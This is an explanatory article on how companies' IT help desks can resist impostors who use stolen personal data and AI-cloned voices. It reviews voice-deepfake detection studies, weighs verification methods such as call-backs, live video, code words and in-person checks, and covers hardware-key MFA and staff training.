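A help desk can turn away an impostor without knowing whether the voice is synthetic, as long as it asks for proof that a voice cannot provide. In June 2025, when Mandiant knew of several airline and transport intrusions that resembled Scattered Spider's, Carmakal urged the industry to tighten the identity checks that help desks make before adding new phone numbers to employees' accounts, as Information Security Buzz reported. That month he also said, in Risky Bulletin's *Scattered Spider goes after aviation sector*, that the group's core methods had stayed the same. Companies could so prepare by training help-desk staff to verify callers and by adopting phishing-resistant MFA based on hardware keys or device-bound passkeys. In January 2026 KBI.Media quoted him as saying that these keys and passkeys resist social engineering in ways that text-message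 codes and push prompts (requests to tap "approve" on a phone) do not.

### Why identity questions fail

On the FBI podcast released in January 2025, Carmakal said some companies verified callers by the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can easily find. Others asked for the name of the employee's supervisor, which he said is sometimes harder to find but still obtainable. Even an unprepared criminal can pass if the help desk coaches them to the right answers, as the Canadian help desk did with its caller.

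By 2025 the callers were usually well prepared. The security company CrowdStrike found that almost all the Scattered Spider incidents it observed that year involved help-desk calls, and that the callers routinely answered verification questions correctly. A Google Cloud report on the group described callers who often asked the technician to repeat a question and then paused for a long time, probably to look through notes or search for the answer.

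Mandiant has gradually ruled out more of these questions. In May 2025, *Defending Against UNC3944* (Mandiant, 2025) advised against relying on dates of birth and the last four Social Security digits. That September, *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues, 2025) added the names of high schools and supervisors. In January 2026, Mandiant told help desks to reject any request supported only by an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because the ShinyHunters attackers already had such data from earlier breaches.

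Asking more questions of the same kind adds little protection, since one stolen personnel file may contain all the answers. The May 2025 guidance suggested asking for information that only insiders know, but an intruder who already controls one employee's account may be able to look that up too. The Stack quoted Mandiant as saying that help desks lack "robust, non-transferable identity verification". A birth date is transferable because anyone who learns it can use it.

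### How well people and software detect cloned voices

A person's voice used to be hard to copy. To test how far that is still true, Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings featuring the voices of 100 public figures and asked whether both came from the same person. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time when both were genuine recordings of one person from different occasions, 59% when the second was a clone of the first speaker, and 26% when they were genuine recordings of two different people.

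A technician who judged callers this way would accept most clones and turn away almost a third of genuine employees. Most of the listeners did not recognise the public figure, so a colleague who knows the voice well might do better, but one experiment gives little reason to count on it. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), participants who knew a university professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

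Listeners are not much better at telling whether a voice is artificial. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites work by Barrington and colleagues (2025), whose participants matched clones to the real speaker about 80% of the time but correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a better result, in which 529 English- and Mandarin-speaking listeners classified 73% of recordings correctly. Even at that accuracy, a determined caller would get through within a few attempts.

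Unlike those studies, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) imitated scam calls, using 16 short clips of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, half read by people and half by software. The 22 participants were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, and they were often fairly confident when wrong. The study is too small to give a reliable error rate, and it used stock voices instead of clones of people the listeners knew.

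The participants relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion. Astranova and Issa advised companies in 2024 to train staff to notice unnatural pauses, unusual fillers and odd repetition. That advice now looks weak, because Bhatti and colleagues could write the "ums" into the software's script. A long pause is still a reason for suspicion, but it may come from a human impostor searching through notes. Training improves detection only modestly, according to the survey of AI-generated voices. The paper on cognitive load cites studies in which people with a computing education did no better than others, so IT staff's background may not protect them.

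Software can detect cloned voices better than people can under favourable conditions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which people and Google's Gemini each tried to pick the genuine recording from a pair. On recordings of meetings, people picked the most convincing clones in 35.6% of rounds and Gemini picked them in 11%. Gemini's results depended on the material, and it picked one cloning system's fakes in 26% of rounds when the recordings were of people reading aloud.

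A help desk has a harder task because it hears only one caller and has no genuine recording of the same moment for comparison. Listeners in that test also noticed that clones lacked the background sounds of a room, but a poor telephone line could hide that clue. An alert from detection software is a good reason to investigate a call, but its absence doesn't justify resetting a login. Accepting a voice as a password is even worse. Tang and Groh expect a bank's voice-authentication system to accept many clones, including some that human listeners would reject.

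### A cloned finance chief asks for a reset

Suppose a caller speaks in the cloned voice of a company's chief financial officer. She says she has lost her phone and needs her MFA moved to a new one before a deal closes in an hour. The technician knows the chief financial officer's voice from company meetings.

Someone who relies on recognising a caller will probably believe a deepfake or cloned voice. Recognition takes no time or money, and people do it automatically. Asking personal questions adds only a minute or two, but an impostor can find the answers through leaked records and a little research.

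The help-desk worker could ask the caller to turn on her camera. Carmakal said on the podcast that some companies had begun to do this, but that help-desk staff don't know what most employees look like. Some companies therefore brought the caller's supervisor onto the call to confirm the face and voice. He thought this could work for "weeks or months" but would be hard to keep up permanently. In this case, it would mean interrupting the chief executive for a password problem, and a large company handles such requests every day.

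Carmakal objected to the work involved. Farshchi, his host, agreed and added that criminals might deepfake the video or clone the voice.

ElAhdan and colleagues nevertheless called live video the most reliable way to identify callers and made it their standard procedure. The technician compares the caller's face with an identity card held beside it and with the photograph in the company's records. Mandiant's January 2026 guidance recommends a similar check only as a temporary measure when the risk is high, which is closer to Carmakal's view. The comparison would stop an impostor who shows his own face, but it is weaker against a deepfake of the finance chief, which would match the photograph. The Hong Kong finance worker who sent $25 million had also seen a convincing fake of an executive on video. There seem to be no published figures for how often a live deepfake with a forged card would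 get past a trained technician.

The caller may also say that her camera is broken. In that case, ElAhdan and colleagues allowed a selfie showing the face, the card and a piece of paper with the date and time. An attacker can take time to prepare a still image, so this exception helps criminals who cannot fake live video. The January 2026 guidance instead calls for another strong check, possibly in person.

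In a call-back, the technician hangs up and phones the number the company already has for the finance chief, as Astranova and Issa recommended. He does not have to judge the voice. The January 2026 guidance forbids password resets requested by phone without this step. Disguising the number on the first call does not help the attacker, because the second call goes to the finance chief's real number. If the finance chief answers and knows nothing about a reset, the company has also discovered the attack.

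Calling an employee back on her recorded number fails if an attacker has taken over that number through a SIM swap, because the attacker can then answer in her cloned voice. It also fails if the attacker has already added a new number to the company's records, so Carmakal's June 2025 warning about adding phone numbers applies here too. The check takes only a few minutes when it works, but an employee who really has lost her phone can't answer the call, and a lost phone is a common reason for needing an MFA reset.

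Astranova and Issa also suggested code words for executives and staff who handle sensitive or financial information, so that a caller with a perfect voice clone would still need the word. But an attacker could trick the finance chief into revealing it in an earlier call, or find it in a message, so they advised agreeing on code words outside the company's systems. Help desk technicians then need a way to check the word without keeping it where an intruder could read it. People also forget code words, and the company has to replace one after each use in case someone overheard it.

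The technician could instead ask the chief executive to approve the reset through a separate channel. The technician has to find the contact details independently, since an attacker could supply an accomplice's number. The check fails if the attacker controls the approver's account or persuades the approver that the request is real. The FBI and CISA reported that Scattered Spider searched victims' Slack, Teams and email for discussion of its intrusions, so a message in the company's own chat may not be separate enough. If the caller is genuine, the company could also lose its deal because of the wait.

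Finally, he could ask her to come to an office with an identity document. A cloned voice or deepfake video wouldn't help an impostor there, but a lookalike or a forged card might. Carmakal says American helpers took fake documents to offices for North Korean workers, so criminals can find people willing to try this. This is the slowest check and can require a day's travel from a remote employee, so it suits an executive's or administrator's account better than a routine reset.

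Voice recognition and video become less reliable as AI improves, because both require someone to judge whether a person seems real. Call-backs, code words, separate approval and in-person checks have other weaknesses, but better clones do not make those worse. Personal questions also do not depend on the voice, but they still fail, so a check must also require something the attacker is unlikely to have. The January 2026 guidance combines video, a manager's approval and a call-back, so an attacker with only a clone and a swapped phone number would still need the manager's approval.

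### Hardware keys and the power to replace them

Stronger login methods give attackers fewer reasons to call. If an employee types a text-message code into a fake login page, the attacker can try to enter it on the real page before it expires. A hardware key or passkey ties its response to the real site's address, so a fake site on another domain cannot capture a usable login, as Salesforce explains. The FBI and CISA say this kind of MFA also withstands SIM swaps and "push bombing", in which attackers send approval prompts until a tired employee accepts one.

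These measures do little to protect the finance chief's account if the help desk will register a new key for anyone who sounds like her. The technician gives the attacker a working key of his own, so he doesn't need to copy or steal hers.

In its May 2025 guidance, Mandiant therefore told companies to require a strong login before employees change their login methods, and to accept new MFA devices only from trusted locations and approved computers. A finance chief who lost one security key but had a spare at home could then replace the lost key without calling anyone. She would need to make the risky phone call and go through the identity checks only when she had lost both. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* recommends limiting what front-line help-desk accounts can modify. A company could use such limits to require a second, more senior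 person for any change to an executive's MFA.

Hardware keys also do not protect people from what they approve after logging in. ElAhdan and colleagues described callers from the group UNC6040 who posed as IT support and guided employees to the real settings page of Salesforce, a customer-database service. There the employees approved a malicious app that could copy the company's data. A hardware key would not block that login, because the employee and the site are both genuine. Carmakal's January 2026 advice also addressed this risk, recommending strict rules on which apps may connect and monitoring for unauthorised device enrolments.

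Employees also need a way to verify callers who claim to be from the help desk. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, September 2026) describes attackers who posed as IT support and stole executives' logged-in sessions. Mandiant advises employees who doubt such a caller to end the conversation and contact a known support channel.

### Time to check and practice at refusing

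A technician who knows the rules may still break them when an impatient executive is on the line. McWalters argued in June 2026 that companies encourage this by measuring help desks on average handle time, the average length of a call. By that measure, a technician who lets an impostor through in two minutes looks more efficient than one who insists on a call-back. He recommended dropping speed targets for calls that involve someone's identity and rewarding staff for following the checks. He gave no figures on whether these changes prevent break-ins, but the slower checks seem unlikely to last without them.

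Companies can test whether staff follow the rules. On the podcast, Carmakal recommended red-team exercises in which companies let testers phone and text employees, as Scattered Spider does. He said many testers concentrate on getting malware onto a computer, which security software has made harder, and that they should also check what an attacker could reach with a stolen login. The tests should include text messages because most companies do not screen them, and a link opened on a phone loads over the mobile network, outside the company's defences.

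He suggested holding tabletop rehearsals separately with technical staff and managers, and sometimes with the board. Executives who have never done one tend to assume the head of security will handle everything. Boards often want to hear about an incident much earlier than managers want to tell them. Farshchi said his company had settled this in advance by agreeing on written thresholds for informing the board.

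A rehearsal can also show whether a company's emergency channel is separate from its network. Carmakal recalled that people responding to an intrusion had moved their discussion to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but one of them installed it on a virtual desktop inside the compromised network. The intruder logged in to that desktop, opened the app, introduced himself in the chat and told the responders how bad they were at security. He could also have used that employee's account to approve a reset.
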